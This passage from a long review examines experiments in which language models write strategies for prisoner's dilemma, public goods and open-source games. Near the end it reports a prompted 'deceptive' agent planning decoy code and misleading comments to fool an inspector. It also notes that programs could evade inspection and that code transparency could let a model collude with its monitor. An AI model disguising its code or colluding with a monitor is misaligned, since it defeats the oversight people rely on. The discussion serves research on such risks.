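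The count for the American models also differs between the papers. The August paper gives 9 of 12. The corrected May paper gives 10 in its discussion, conclusion and correction note, but its abstract and results table still give 9. Zúñiga Bolívar compares the 9 with 6 of 12 for the Chinese models and finds no significant difference (p = 0.21). With 10, the same test gives p = 0.08, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. Neither result deserves much weight because most of the combinations are near ties.

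More runs reduce only the error from chance in the Moran process. All 500 runs for a condition use the same 75 programs, and if the model answered the same prompts again, it would write 75 different ones with somewhat different payoffs. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges that the conclusions of the May study apply only to the libraries it used. Generating several libraries per prompt would show how much the results vary between libraries, and it would be cheap. The 24 libraries in the August study, 1,800 strategies in all, cost $39.90 to generate.

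### Self-critique makes aggression pay better

Zúñiga Bolívar defines an Index of Differential Capabilities to compare how well a model writes strategies for different attitudes. The index is the average payoff of the aggressive strategies divided by that of the cooperative strategies. Both averages give equal weight to aggressive, cooperative and neutral opponents. An index of 1 means that both attitudes earn the same, and a lower value means that the cooperative strategies earn more.

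The table shows the index and the most important payoffs per round for three of the models. The indices for the two older models were calculated from the payoffs that Willis and colleagues published.

| Model and prompt | Aggressor v. aggressor | Cooperator v. aggressor | Aggressor v. cooperator | Cooperator v. cooperator | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, direct | 1.81 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 3.00 | 0.82 |
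| ChatGPT-4o, self-critique | 2.20 | 2.53 | 2.57 | 2.99 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 2.99 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-critique | 1.87 | 2.10 | 2.18 | 2.86 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 1.00 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 2.98 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, self-critique | 2.43 | 2.77 | 2.82 | 3.00 | 0.91 |

Self-critique raised the index for all ten models. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, a short conference version of the original study, Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) explain that ChatGPT-4o improved because it rewrote its aggressive strategies to cooperate more after criticising them, which raised the earnings of both players in a match. The same seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its cooperative strategies cooperated in a larger share of rounds than its aggressive ones, by 56 percentage points under the direct prompt but only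 16 after self-critique.

Willis and colleagues consider this potentially dangerous, because an aggressive strategy that earns more is more likely to spread. From the 8:2:2 start without noise, self-critique increased aggressive takeovers for nine of the ten models, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 they rose from 12% to 59%. But the strategies that take over are also milder after self-critique, so the label "aggressive", which reflects what the prompt asked for, is a poor guide to how they play. A population of only Claude's revised aggressors earns 2.43 points per player per round, compared with 1 point for a population of its original aggressors and 3 points for full cooperation.

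ChatGPT-4o is the exception. Its index rose from 0.82 to 0.87, yet aggressive takeovers from the 8:2:2 start fell from 66% to 49%. When most players are aggressive, a strategy's success depends mainly on how it scores against aggressors. Before self-critique, aggressors scored 1.81 points against other aggressors, while cooperators scored 1.55. Afterwards, aggressors scored 2.20 and cooperators 2.53. The index gives equal weight to all three kinds of opponent, so it may not reflect such a reversal.

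Two of the Gemini libraries show the same weakness in the index. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the scenario prompt has an index of 0.82 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the direct prompt has 0.81, but their payoffs differ. In a population with eight aggressors, Flash's aggressors score about 7% more than its cooperative players, while Pro's cooperative players score about 20% more than its aggressors. Aggressors therefore took over in 65% of Flash's runs and 36% of Pro's. The full set of payoffs is a better basis for predicting takeovers, because the index leaves out the information that decides them.

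### Noise removes most of the aggressors' handicap

The three studies include 60 comparisons between a condition with noise and the same condition without it. In 59 of them, aggressors won more runs with noise. The exception is ChatGPT-4o with the direct prompt from the 8:2:2 start, where the aggressors' share of wins fell from 66% to 59% with noise, a change within the margin of error.

Willis and colleagues suggest that noise makes aggression harder to detect. Without noise, a sudden defection must be an attempt to exploit the opponent, but with noise it may be an accident. The opponent therefore has less reason to retaliate, and a restrained aggressor can exploit it more without being punished.

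Their payoffs mostly point to a simpler cause, which is that noise disrupts cooperation between cooperative strategies. With the direct prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies earned 2.99 points a round from each other without noise and 2.07 with it, while its aggressive strategies earned about the same against them (1.42 without noise and 1.45 with it). ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies fell from 3.00 to 2.62 among themselves, and its aggressive strategies gained only 0.08 against them. With the scenario prompt, however, Claude's aggressive strategies gained 0.18 points against cooperative strategies and 0.55 against each other, so hidden aggression may have played some part.

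The mechanism is clearest in Qwen3-Max's strategies. Under the direct prompt without noise, its aggressive strategies never cooperated and earned almost exactly 1 point a round against every opponent. Its cooperative strategies earned 3 points a round from each other and 1 from aggressors. All 25 strategies within each attitude had the same cooperation rate, so the payoffs barely depended on which strategies the players drew. The fixation formula assumes fixed payoffs, and its predictions closely matched the simulations here. It predicted aggressive takeovers in 1.0% of runs from the balanced start and 20% from the 8:2:2 start, compared with 1% and 19% in the simulations.

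One would expect these results if the aggressors played Always Defect and everyone else played Tit for Tat. With 10% noise, two Tit for Tat players each score about 2.25 points a round against each other, down from 3. Always Defect scores about 1.60 against Tit for Tat, up from 1, partly because noise sometimes flips its moves to cooperation and Tit for Tat cooperates in return. With four defectors among twelve players, the Tit for Tat players' lead in fitness shrinks from 127% to 23%. By the formula, the defectors would then take over in 17% of runs from the balanced start and 54% from the 8:2:2 start.

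Qwen's aggressors did much better than that with noise, winning 44% and 77%. Part of the reason may be that in the 2026 studies the models wrote separate libraries for the noisy games, so adding noise changed both the game and the programs. Either Qwen's cooperative strategies for noisy games performed worse than Tit for Tat, or its aggressive ones were more effective than constant defection. Playing the original library with noise would separate the effect of the noise from that of the new programs.

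Zúñiga Bolívar describes noise as a universal threat. Averaged over the eight newer models and all three prompts, noise raised the aggressive share from 12% to 32% with the balanced start and from 41% to 66% with the 8:2:2 start. The shares with noise are close to the neutral benchmarks of 33% and 67%, so in a typical library noise cancels the selection against aggressors and leaves the result close to chance. With noise, selection favors aggressors in some libraries, such as DeepSeek's, where they beat the benchmark under all three prompts from both starts.

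Whether newer models handle noise better depends on the measure. Zúñiga Bolívar measures how much noise lowers the cooperative share from the balanced start, and treats the newer model's improvement as unconfirmed because the older figures come from only 100 runs. The drop averages 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the newer model does worse on the aggressive share, which noise raised by an average of 17 points, compared with 12 for the older one. The measures differ because the newer model's neutral strategies also lost many runs under noise, which the cooperative share doesn't capture.

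### Differences between companies and countries

The title *Not a Monolith* refers to the Chinese models. With the direct prompt, the balanced start and no noise, aggressors won 9% of runs for DeepSeek, 8% for GLM, 2% for Kimi and 1% for Qwen. Four of the six pairwise differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The four American models in the May study ranged from 2% to 14%, and the models from each country averaged 5.0%. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that a company's training matters more than its country.

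The averages are equal only in that condition. With noise added, the direct prompt gives averages of 22% for the American models and 37% for the Chinese ones, a gap of 15 points. The spread within each country is about as large, at 17 points among the American models and 16 among the Chinese. The countries do differ, then, but in both conditions the differences within each country are at least as large as the gap between them. Part of that gap may also come from the studies' different methods of turning prose into code.

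The evidence that the company is the deciding factor is even weaker. Each study has only one model from most companies, so it can't separate the effect of the company from that of the model. Google is the only company with two models in the same study. With the direct prompt, aggressors won 2% of runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger difference than between any two of the four Chinese companies' models in the same condition.

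The grouping of the Chinese models is also unstable. Zúñiga Bolívar groups Qwen and Kimi as resistant to takeover and DeepSeek and GLM as prone to it, but in the noisy games with the direct prompt, Qwen's aggressors won more often than those of any other model. The wording of the prompt also has a large effect. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 without noise, switching from the direct to the self-critique prompt raised aggressive takeovers from the 8:2:2 start by 47 points, while the largest difference between any two of the eight newer models with the same prompt was 38 points. A company choosing a model for agents that will deal with one another would learn little from a ranking made with a single prompt.

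### The model that turns prose into code

A strategy written in prose usually leaves details open. For example, "retaliate against repeated defection but remain willing to forgive" doesn't specify how many defections count as repeated, how long the retaliation lasts or what ends it. In these experiments, a language model fills in these details when it turns the description into a program, and one that tends to choose long punishments would produce a harsher program from the same description. A small difference in forgiveness can determine whether two cooperative players recover from a mistake, especially in noisy games.

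In the May study, each model translated its own strategies into code, so a difference between Claude and Gemini could come from the ideas or from the coding. For the August study, Zúñiga Bolívar had GPT-5.4 Mini translate all the strategies. This prevents a lab from doing badly just because its own model writes poor code, but GPT-5.4 Mini may still understand one model's descriptions better than another's.

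In the original experiment, Willis and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o translate both models' strategies into code, so that differences in coding ability would not affect the comparison. Zúñiga Bolívar mistakenly says that each provider's model translated its own strategies, as in the May study. The August study's fixed translator is therefore a return to the original design. However, ChatGPT-4o was also one of the two competitors, and may have understood its own prose better than Claude's. The August translator, GPT-5.4 Mini, had no strategies of its own in the comparison.

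The mistake affects comparisons between generations of models. Zúñiga Bolívar describes the protocol of the May study as identical to the original, but ChatGPT-4o translated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies for the tournament, while Claude itself translated those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the difference between the two models' results could come from the change of translator.

To test how much the translator matters, Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 retranslate eight randomly chosen strategies from the 75 in each library, then repeated the runs from the balanced start without noise. The attitude that won the most runs changed in five of the twelve combinations. All five changes were between cooperative and neutral, and they raised the number of combinations in which cooperative won the most runs from 6 to 9. Aggressive shares moved by at most 4 points, and the differences between the labs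 remained.

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes from this that the aggressive shares do not depend on the translator, but the test is too weak to show that. It replaced only 8 of the 75 programs in each library, so even a translator with a strong influence might have changed the total only slightly. The largest change, from 9% to 13% for DeepSeek with the direct prompt, is about two standard errors, and replacing all 75 programs could have a much larger effect. The five changes of winner are also weak evidence about the translator, because they all occurred where cooperative and neutral strategies were nearly tied and chance alone could have reversed the order.

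A better test would translate every strategy with several models and compare the complete results. Researchers could also ask for Python directly, which would remove the separate translator but make the results depend again on each model's coding ability. Willis and colleagues repaired faulty programs where they could, while the 2026 protocol replaced any strategy that failed to run. If complicated strategies fail more often, replacing them would leave a library with simpler strategies than the model first proposed.

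### What a fixed library can measure

Each run compares strategies written by the same model, so an attitude's success also depends on how well that model writes strategies with other attitudes. Aggressive strategies may fail because the model writes them badly or because its cooperative strategies retaliate well. None of the three studies mixed strategies from different models in one population, so their results don't show whether Claude's cooperative strategies would resist Gemini's aggressive ones.

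A low aggressive share is also weak evidence about a model's values. Willis and colleagues suggest that training models to follow human values may have given them a preference for cooperation. But a model with no preference would get almost the same results as Qwen did without noise if it wrote Always Defect when asked for aggression and Tit for Tat otherwise, because of the game's payoffs. The neutral strategies cooperated almost as much as the cooperative ones, which is better evidence of a cooperative tendency. This could also be because Tit for Tat is the best-known strategy for the game and a natural choice when the prompt specifies no attitude.

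The model writes all the strategies before the first match, so the winning strategies don't improve during a run. Each match draws at random from the 25 programs for an attitude, so the population can't concentrate on the best of them either. The experiments therefore measure how well a model writes for each attitude on its first attempt, or after one round of self-critique. If the model could see which aggressive strategies had lost and rewrite them, it might fix the weaknesses that keep aggression rare here, but its cooperative strategies might improve just as much. Experiments on a fixed set of strategies can't show which kind would improve faster.

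## Selection by imitation in groups of 4 and 64

In the two-player Moran runs without noise, the strategies that models wrote to be aggressive took over less often than chance alone would predict. Several of the same researchers then studied games with more players. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who each choose a language model and an attitude for their agent, and who may switch when another user's agent earns more. Agents in groups of 4 gained most of the possible benefit of cooperation. In groups of 64, selfish agents took over most of the population and the benefit largely disappeared.

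### Three games for a group

In the public goods game, each player has one unit and either contributes it (cooperates) or keeps it (defects). The total contribution grows by a factor k, which lies between 1 and the number of players n, and all players share the result equally. A player's payoff for one round is

(1 − c) + (k/n) × (total contributions)

where c is 1 if the player contributes and 0 if it doesn't. With k = 2, everyone earns 2 units if all contribute and 1 unit if nobody does. But a contributor gets back only k/n of its own unit, which is half a unit in a group of 4 and 0.03 units in a group of 64. Unless k rises with the size of the group, a larger group therefore weakens the private incentive to contribute.

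In the collective risk game, the players can avert a shared loss only if enough of them contribute. A simple version of such a game pays

(1 − c) + B if at least m players contribute, and (1 − c) otherwise

where B is the value of averting the loss. A contribution pays for itself only if it is the one that brings the group up to m. With fewer contributors it is wasted, and with more it is unnecessary.

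In the common resource game, the players harvest a shared stock, such as fish, that regrows between rounds. A player's payoff is the amount it takes, and cooperating means taking less. In the basic form of the game,

next stock = current stock − total harvest + regrowth

Heavy harvesting pays well at first but leaves less for everyone in later rounds, including the players who held back.

To compare the games, Willis, Zhao and colleagues express welfare as a percentage of the gap between the lowest and highest total payoffs a group could earn.

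### The strategies

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described 512 collective and 512 selfish strategies for each game, 9,216 in all, and then turned their own descriptions into Python. The prompts used four different words for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for collective strategies and "opportunistic" and "self-interested" for selfish ones.

According to the prompt, the players are anonymous. After each round they learn how many of their opponents cooperated, but not which ones, so the programs mostly react to that number. In the public goods game, a typical collective program by GPT-5.4 Mini contributes in the first round and continues as long as at least half the group, including itself, contributed in the previous round. Claude's typical collective program is more forgiving and contributes a quarter of the time even when none of the others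 do. GPT's typical selfish program keeps its unit in the first round and permanently stops cooperating after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half of the others contributed.

The researchers also ran the programs against every possible sequence of opponents' behaviour in a four-player game of seven rounds. Selfish strategies from all three models almost always defected in the last round, because the players know when the game ends and nobody can retaliate afterwards. Of the three models, Gemini wrote the most cooperative selfish strategies and the least cooperative collective ones.

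### One generation

Each simulated user has two genes, one for the model and one for the attitude. A generation has five steps:

1. The users' agents play in random groups of 4 or 64, with four games per agent in the main runs. The simulation scales their payoffs to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Each user compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen peer.
3. The user copies the peer's model and attitude with a probability that depends on the difference.
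4. Each gene has a 0.25% chance of mutating.
5. The user draws a fresh strategy from the library for its current model and attitude.

Because of the last step, users copy a choice of model and attitude, never a particular program. Selection therefore acts on the average quality of each library, as it did in the two-player runs.

The copying probability follows the Fermi rule, 1 / (1 + e^(−w × D)), where D is now the peer's payoff minus the user's. The main runs use a selection strength of w = 1, which makes selection weak because payoffs are on a scale from 0 to 1. If the peer is ahead by 0.1, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1)), or 52.5%, compared with 50% for a peer with the same payoff.

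| Strength of selection | Peer ahead by 0.1 | Peer ahead by 0.5 | Peer ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.25 | 50.6% | 53.1% | 56.2% |
| w = 1 | 52.5% | 62.2% | 73.1% |
| w = 4 | 59.9% | 88.1% | 98.2% |

Small advantages still accumulate over generations. A user who is behind by 0.1 copies the leader 52.5% of the time, while the leader copies the user who is behind 47.5% of the time. Because of this difference of 5 percentage points, a type with share x gains about 0.05 × x × (1 − x) per generation in the large-population formula that Traulsen and Nowak derived for this rule. At that rate, a type with a steady lead of 0.1 would grow from half the population to 90% in about 44 generations.

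### What selection did to the groups

In groups of 4, welfare was 65% of the possible range in the public goods game, 57% in the collective risk game and 91% in the common resource game. In groups of 64, it was 4%, 23% and 15%. Collective attitudes made up only 9% to 19% of the population in the larger groups.

With a selfish majority, groups of 64 never averted the loss in the collective risk game, so the 23% doesn't mean that large groups handled it better than the other games. The worst result in that game is to contribute and still miss the threshold, so a group in which everybody defects scores above zero. In the public goods game, universal defection is the worst result, and a score of 4% is close to it.

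The researchers repeated the runs with weaker selection, with stronger selection, and with 16 games per agent in each generation instead of four. Each cell gives welfare as a percentage of the possible range, with the collective share of the population in brackets.

| Game and group size | w = 0.25 | w = 1, 16 games | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 71 (53) | 63 (40) | 49 (18) |
| Collective risk, 4 | 67 (26) | 57 (19) | 56 (24) |
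| Common resource, 4 | 83 (61) | 90 (54) | 94 (12) |
| Public goods, 64 | 19 (23) | 4 (10) | 1 (4) |
| Collective risk, 64 | 26 (24) | 23 (9) | 24 (3) |
| Common resource, 64 | 24 (36) | 14 (20) | 8 (6) |

With 16 games, welfare was within two points of the main runs. Large groups did badly at every strength of selection, so that result doesn't depend on setting w = 1.

The good results in small groups are more fragile. Mutation alone would keep the two attitudes at about 50% each on average. In the public goods game with groups of 4, the collective share falls from 53% to 18% as selection gets stronger, so selection works against collective attitudes there too. The 65% welfare in the main runs is therefore partly due to weak selection.

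The share of collective users can be a misleading guide to welfare. In the common resource game with w = 4 and groups of 4, only 12% of users had a collective attitude, yet welfare was 94%. Gemini's selfish strategies made up 87% of that population, and they manage the resource well in small groups.

Mutation may also account for most of the collective users who remain in groups of 64. If selfish users had a steady lead of 0.1 and every attitude mutation switched the attitude, selection and mutation would balance with about 5% of users collective. A smaller lead would leave more. Stronger selection should then reduce the collective share, and it did in all three games. In the public goods runs with 16 games, the model with the most selfish users also had the most collective ones, as expected if mutation keeps turning some selfish users collective. In those runs, 66% of users had selfish GPT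 agents and 7% had collective ones, compared with 6% and 1% for Claude. The 9% to 19% of users who remain collective is therefore poor evidence that collective strategies can survive selection in large groups.

### Why Tit for Tat loses its grip

In a two-player game, a player who defects against Tit for Tat loses all of its partner's cooperation in the next round. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2015) describes a version for groups called proportional Tit for Tat, which cooperates with a probability equal to the fraction of the other players who cooperated in the last round.

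Suppose one player always defects and everyone else starts by cooperating and plays this strategy. In a group of 4, each of the others sees two of its three fellow players cooperate, so its cooperation drops to 67% in the second round. After ten rounds it is about 2%. In a group of 64, each of the others sees 62 of 63 cooperate, so its cooperation barely drops. After ten rounds they still cooperate 85% of the time, and the defector has done well at their expense throughout.

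A stricter rule, such as contributing in the first round and then only while everyone else does, would react faster but has the opposite weakness. Suppose half the population follows this rule, the other half always defects, and k is 2. In groups of 4, the strict cooperators earn half a unit less than the defectors in the first round. But one time in eight, a strict cooperator's three partners are also strict cooperators, and each of the four then earns one unit more per round than a defector does in a group where contributions have stopped. The strict cooperators therefore earn more on average if the game lasts at least six rounds. In groups of 64, the chance that all 63 partners are strict cooperators is about one in nine quintillion. Even if strict cooperators made up 90% of the population, the game would have to last more than 700 rounds before they earned more on average.

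In a large group, cooperation under a strict rule breaks down at the first defector. A lenient rule such as GPT's threshold of one half keeps more groups cooperating, but defectors can exploit it. If 40 of 64 players contribute, the other 24 each earn one unit more per round than the contributors, who keep contributing because more than half the group does.

Hilbe and colleagues derive how forgiving a strategy can be before a lone defector gains from it. They describe a strategy by its slope s, which determines how closely the other players' average payoff follows the player's own. At s = 1, which is proportional Tit for Tat, the two payoffs are equal. A generous strategy has a lower slope and lets the others earn more than the player using it when cooperation is incomplete. It resists a lone defector only if 1 − s is less than 1/(n − 1). This limit is 1/3 in a group of 4 and 1/63 in a group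 of 64.

### Luck in the draw, and group selection

An earlier version of the language-model study explained cooperation in small groups by group selection. Groups made up entirely of collective agents are much more common when groups are small, and other users copy them because they earn so much. If the population is split evenly between the two attitudes, one in 16 groups of 4 is entirely collective, while a group of 64 practically never is.

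This explanation is incomplete, at least under the later copying rule. If agents always contributed or always kept their unit, random grouping would give both kinds the same partners on average. Defectors would earn 1 − k/n more than contributors in groups of any size, and the gains in all-collective groups would not make up for the losses in mixed ones. Collective agents gain an advantage only if they stop contributing when too few others do, because this denies selfish agents the benefit of mixed groups. Small groups help because agents can respond to each other and random draws produce enough good groups to make responding worthwhile.

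The runs with 16 games partly test whether cooperation depends on lucky matches. With only four games, some collective agents happen to meet good partners every time, which is rarer with 16. If cooperation depended on this luck, welfare in groups of 4 should have fallen, but it barely changed. At w = 1, the copying probability rises almost linearly with the payoff difference, so average payoffs matter much more than occasional very high ones.

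Biologists also use "group selection" in a narrower sense. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* reserves the term for competition both among individuals within groups and among the groups themselves. In the imitation runs, users compare themselves with individuals, and groups don't compete as units. Zhang and Perc (2016), in *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, simulated groups that came into conflict with a certain probability. The strategy that eventually dominated could not be exploited within its group and contributed fully when matched with others of its own type, which helped its group against other groups. Their result suggests that competition between groups could rescue cooperation, but only with conditional strategies.

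### Comparison with the two-player runs

Selection worked against aggression in the two-player studies but favoured selfishness in this one. These results seem contradictory, but the studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Two-player Moran runs | Imitation in groups | Tested on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players per game | 2 | 4 or 64 | Yes, 4 against 64 |
| What players observe | Their opponent's moves | The number of cooperators | No |
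| Attitudes | Aggressive, cooperative, neutral | Collective, selfish | No |
| Models in a population | One | Three | No |
| Mutation | None | 0.25% per gene | No |
| Copying | In proportion to payoff | Fermi rule | Only its strength |

The number of players is the best-supported explanation for the collapse in welfare, which occurred when only the group size changed from 4 to 64. Hilbe and colleagues found the same pattern without any language models. They used the same copying formula for a population with five strategies, including Always Defect, proportional Tit for Tat and a generous strategy. The generous strategy was the most common in groups of fewer than six, and more selfish strategies prevailed in larger groups. *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* extends this result beyond a few chosen strategies. Among strategies that can resist invaders, cooperative ones become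 rarer relative to selfish ones as the group grows.

Mutation and the copying rule are unlikely causes. Mutation pushes the attitudes towards equal shares, so it increases the collective minority in large groups. In the two-player game with ChatGPT-4o's average payoffs per round, aggressive takeovers became rarer when the Fermi rule with w = 1 replaced the Moran rule.

The difference in the attitudes prompted is harder to rule out as a cause of the contrast. An aggressive strategy can provoke retaliation that lowers its own score, whereas a model asked for a selfish strategy may write one that cooperates whenever cooperation raises its score. In a long two-player game, a selfish player could sensibly choose Tit for Tat. Running the selfish and collective prompts in the two-player game would show how much of the contrast comes from the wording of the prompts.

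Anonymity alone probably doesn't explain the low welfare in groups of 64. In the earlier version of the study, the prompt described everyone's past actions as visible to all players, and groups of 64 still reached only 12%, 20% and 5% of the possible welfare in the three games. Other parts of the design differed too, so this is only weak evidence. But even when players know who defected, they can't punish only the defector in a public goods game, because withholding a contribution hurts everyone equally.

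People do better when they can target free riders. In *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016), groups of about 39 people played a public goods game and, after each round, a prisoner's dilemma with their two nearest neighbours. Participants cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little, and those low contributors gave more after both neighbours had defected against them. The language-model agents had no such second game and could not communicate.

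### What the checks leave open

Willis, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the prompts' eight attitude words produced the intended behaviour. Strategies written for a given word were usually closer to others with the same attitude than to those with the opposite one. The exception was the word "collective" in the common resource game, where all three models wrote strategies closer to the selfish ones. Using four words per attitude reduces the effect of such exceptions. The researchers also tried a different public goods multiplier, k = 3, without selection, and the models behaved much as before.

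These checks vary one setting at a time and leave out the mutation rate. As in the two-player studies, the published standard errors, mostly one or two percentage points, cover only repeated simulations with the same libraries. Two group sizes are also too few to locate the point at which cooperation breaks down. In an account published by City St George's, a London university, Flint et al. recommend testing a range of sizes because behaviour can change qualitatively as groups grow. Their study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), used a coordination task, but the advice applies here too.

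The simulated users are also simpler than real customers. They can see what others earn and switch freely, while real users may stay loyal to a brand or never learn how well other people's agents do. The simulations are therefore better evidence of which strategies imitation favors than of how fast a market would shift toward them.

In the abstract of the first version, from February 2026, Willis, Zhao and colleagues reported that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes for society than older ones when agents put individual gain first. Zúñiga Bolívar contrasted this finding with the better results of newer models in two-player games. The claim needs particular care because the later abstract no longer includes it. That abstract instead reports large differences between three current models, which can't show a trend over time.

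The ranking of models changed as well. The earlier version had six models, a 10% mutation rate and a different copying rule. The 64 users with the highest payoffs, out of 512, kept their strategies, and the rest copied others in proportion to payoff. Claude Haiku 4.5 with an "exploitative" attitude ranked first in all 100 public goods runs at both group sizes. In the later public goods runs with groups of 64, GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies were the most common, and Claude's were far less common. Both versions found poor outcomes in large groups, but the evidence doesn't support a general claim that newer models make them worse.

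## Players that read code, inherit advice or decide move by move

In the Moran and imitation experiments, models wrote every program before the tournament, and the programs could react only to their opponents' moves. Three other experiments changed these conditions. In one, each program received its opponent's source code. In another, new players received advice from the survivors of the previous generation. In the third, the model picked every move itself instead of writing a program.

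### Games with open source code

In an open-source game, players submit programs, and each program receives the other's code as an input. Suppose a program for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they get 3 points each. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player can score more by changing only their own program. Without access to code, the only equilibrium of the one-round game is mutual defection.

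This program recognizes its copies without a handshake of opening moves, but renaming one variable in one copy would make the two defect against each other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for programs that look for similar rather than identical code. Ten pairs of these programs, written without coordination, played 20 rounds each and cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. Reading code may have contributed little to this, because the prompt suggested opening with cooperation and falling back on Tit for Tat, and two plain Tit for Tat players would have cooperated in every round.

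To respond well to a program, a model must work out what the program does. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this with 239 human-written programs from a public library. The model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates, and the researchers checked each prediction against a real match. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% of its predictions correct on the original code. Its accuracy was also 88% after the researchers removed the comments and replaced the class names, and 84% when they scrambled every name. Weaker models improved greatly when asked to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for example, rose from 40% to 80% on the original code.

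These scores are hard to judge because the paper doesn't report how many programs have each label. Always giving the more common label would score at least 50%, and more if most of the programs share it. The models also did worse on the 85 programs that make random choices, and some of those errors may be unavoidable. A program that defects at random in 5% of rounds has about a 60% chance of playing ten rounds without defecting. If its label comes from a single match, even a model that understood the code perfectly would often get the label wrong.

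The question is also narrow. Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat both count as cooperative, although only Always Cooperate is open to exploitation. A program that cooperates for ten rounds and then defects forever would also count as cooperative.

### Three objectives and two games

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2 write programs for one of three objectives:

- The plain maximiser tries to get the highest score it can and to defend it.
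- The cooperative type also wants a high score, but without deceiving or harming its opponent. It may defend itself against exploitation.
- The deceptive type may mislead its opponent whenever that helps, including through the logic or presentation of its code.

Each pair of agents played ten matches of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated this ten times. Before each new match, the model received the opponent's previous program and the results so far, then wrote a new program. When that program ran, it received the opponent's current code. It could search this code for patterns but couldn't call a model to interpret it.

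The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. But GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found that only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. Most of the adaptation therefore happened between matches, when the model read the opponent's old code and rewrote its own.

The two games were the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The combined score therefore rises by 1 when a player takes a coin of their own colour and falls by 1 when they take one of the other colour. Two players who were equally likely to take either colour would average zero.

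In both games, all three types generally scored best against cooperative opponents. The deceptive type did not do much better than its opponents despite its instructions.

### Replicator dynamics

To find out which objective would spread, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used replicator dynamics, a standard model of selection in a very large population. It is a continuous version of the rule that Axelrod used to update shares:

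rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × [(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx]

Here xᵢ is the share of type i, and A is a table of average payoffs in which each entry gives what one type earns against another. The term (Ax)ᵢ is the average payoff of type i against the current mix of players, and xᵀAx is the average payoff of the whole population. A type grows if it earns more than the population average and shrinks if it earns less. (The paper prints the equation without the brackets, but the shares would then not keep adding up to 1.)

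In matches of 50 rounds, Tit for Tat earns 3 points a round against itself and 0.98 against Always Defect. Always Defect earns 1.08 against Tit for Tat and 1 against itself. If each has half the population, Tit for Tat averages 1.99 points and the population averages 1.515, so Tit for Tat's share grows at a rate of 0.5 × (1.99 − 1.515), or about 0.24. Its share grows if it starts above about 1% and shrinks if it starts below that, so a population made up entirely of either strategy is stable, though the defecting one only barely.

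Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also found two stable populations in the prisoner's dilemma, one all cooperative and one all deceptive. In the Coin Game, the plain maximiser took over the population whatever the starting mix.

They suggest that the cooperative type does well in the prisoner's dilemma because reciprocity is simple to program there. A program can punish a defection by repeating the opponent's last move. In the Coin Game, a program has to work out from positions on a grid whether the opponent stole a coin, and then reach one of the opponent's coins to retaliate. The programs' complexity fits this explanation. It fell from match to match in the prisoner's dilemma, as the agents settled on variants of Tit for Tat, and rose in the Coin Game until the last match. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the Coin Game rewards taking coins even against competent retaliation. Entering a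 well-designed reciprocal program written by a person would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

The calculation also assumes fixed payoffs, so the model does not write new programs to suit the population as one type spreads. All the programs come from Kimi K2, so it is unknown whether the cooperative type would persist with another model.

### Reading code as a safeguard

The prediction test gives only limited support for relying on a model to inspect written strategies. Even o4-mini misjudged about 29 of the 239 programs on a simple question about one known opponent. The task is harder in an open-source game, since a program can behave differently for every opponent's code. It could cooperate with the programs that an inspector is likely to try and exploit others. An inspector therefore needs to run a program, which reliably shows what it does against the opponents tried,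 and also to read it, which is the only way to find behaviour that those opponents don't trigger.

In one run of the Coin Game, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent's code followed a fixed rule, and planned to predict the opponent's next step and choose the best reply. Its written plan included a decoy function that would never run, harmless-sounding names, and comments describing the program as a slightly improved greedy rule. The finished program has no decoy, and its loop of predicted replies is easy to see. It also has no comments, because the coding prompt had forbidden them, which removed part of the disguise. An inspector would have learned more about the agent's intentions from the plan than from the code, so it makes sense to keep and check both. The prompt had invited deception, so the case doesn't show how often rewriting loops would produce it otherwise.

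This agent could plan its attack only because it had its opponent's code. Publishing code therefore helps rivals as well as inspectors. It can also help agents cooperate when they should not, such as a model and the model assigned to monitor it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which giving programs more information about each other increased cooperation, and points out that such cooperation can amount to collusion.

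### Advice from the survivors

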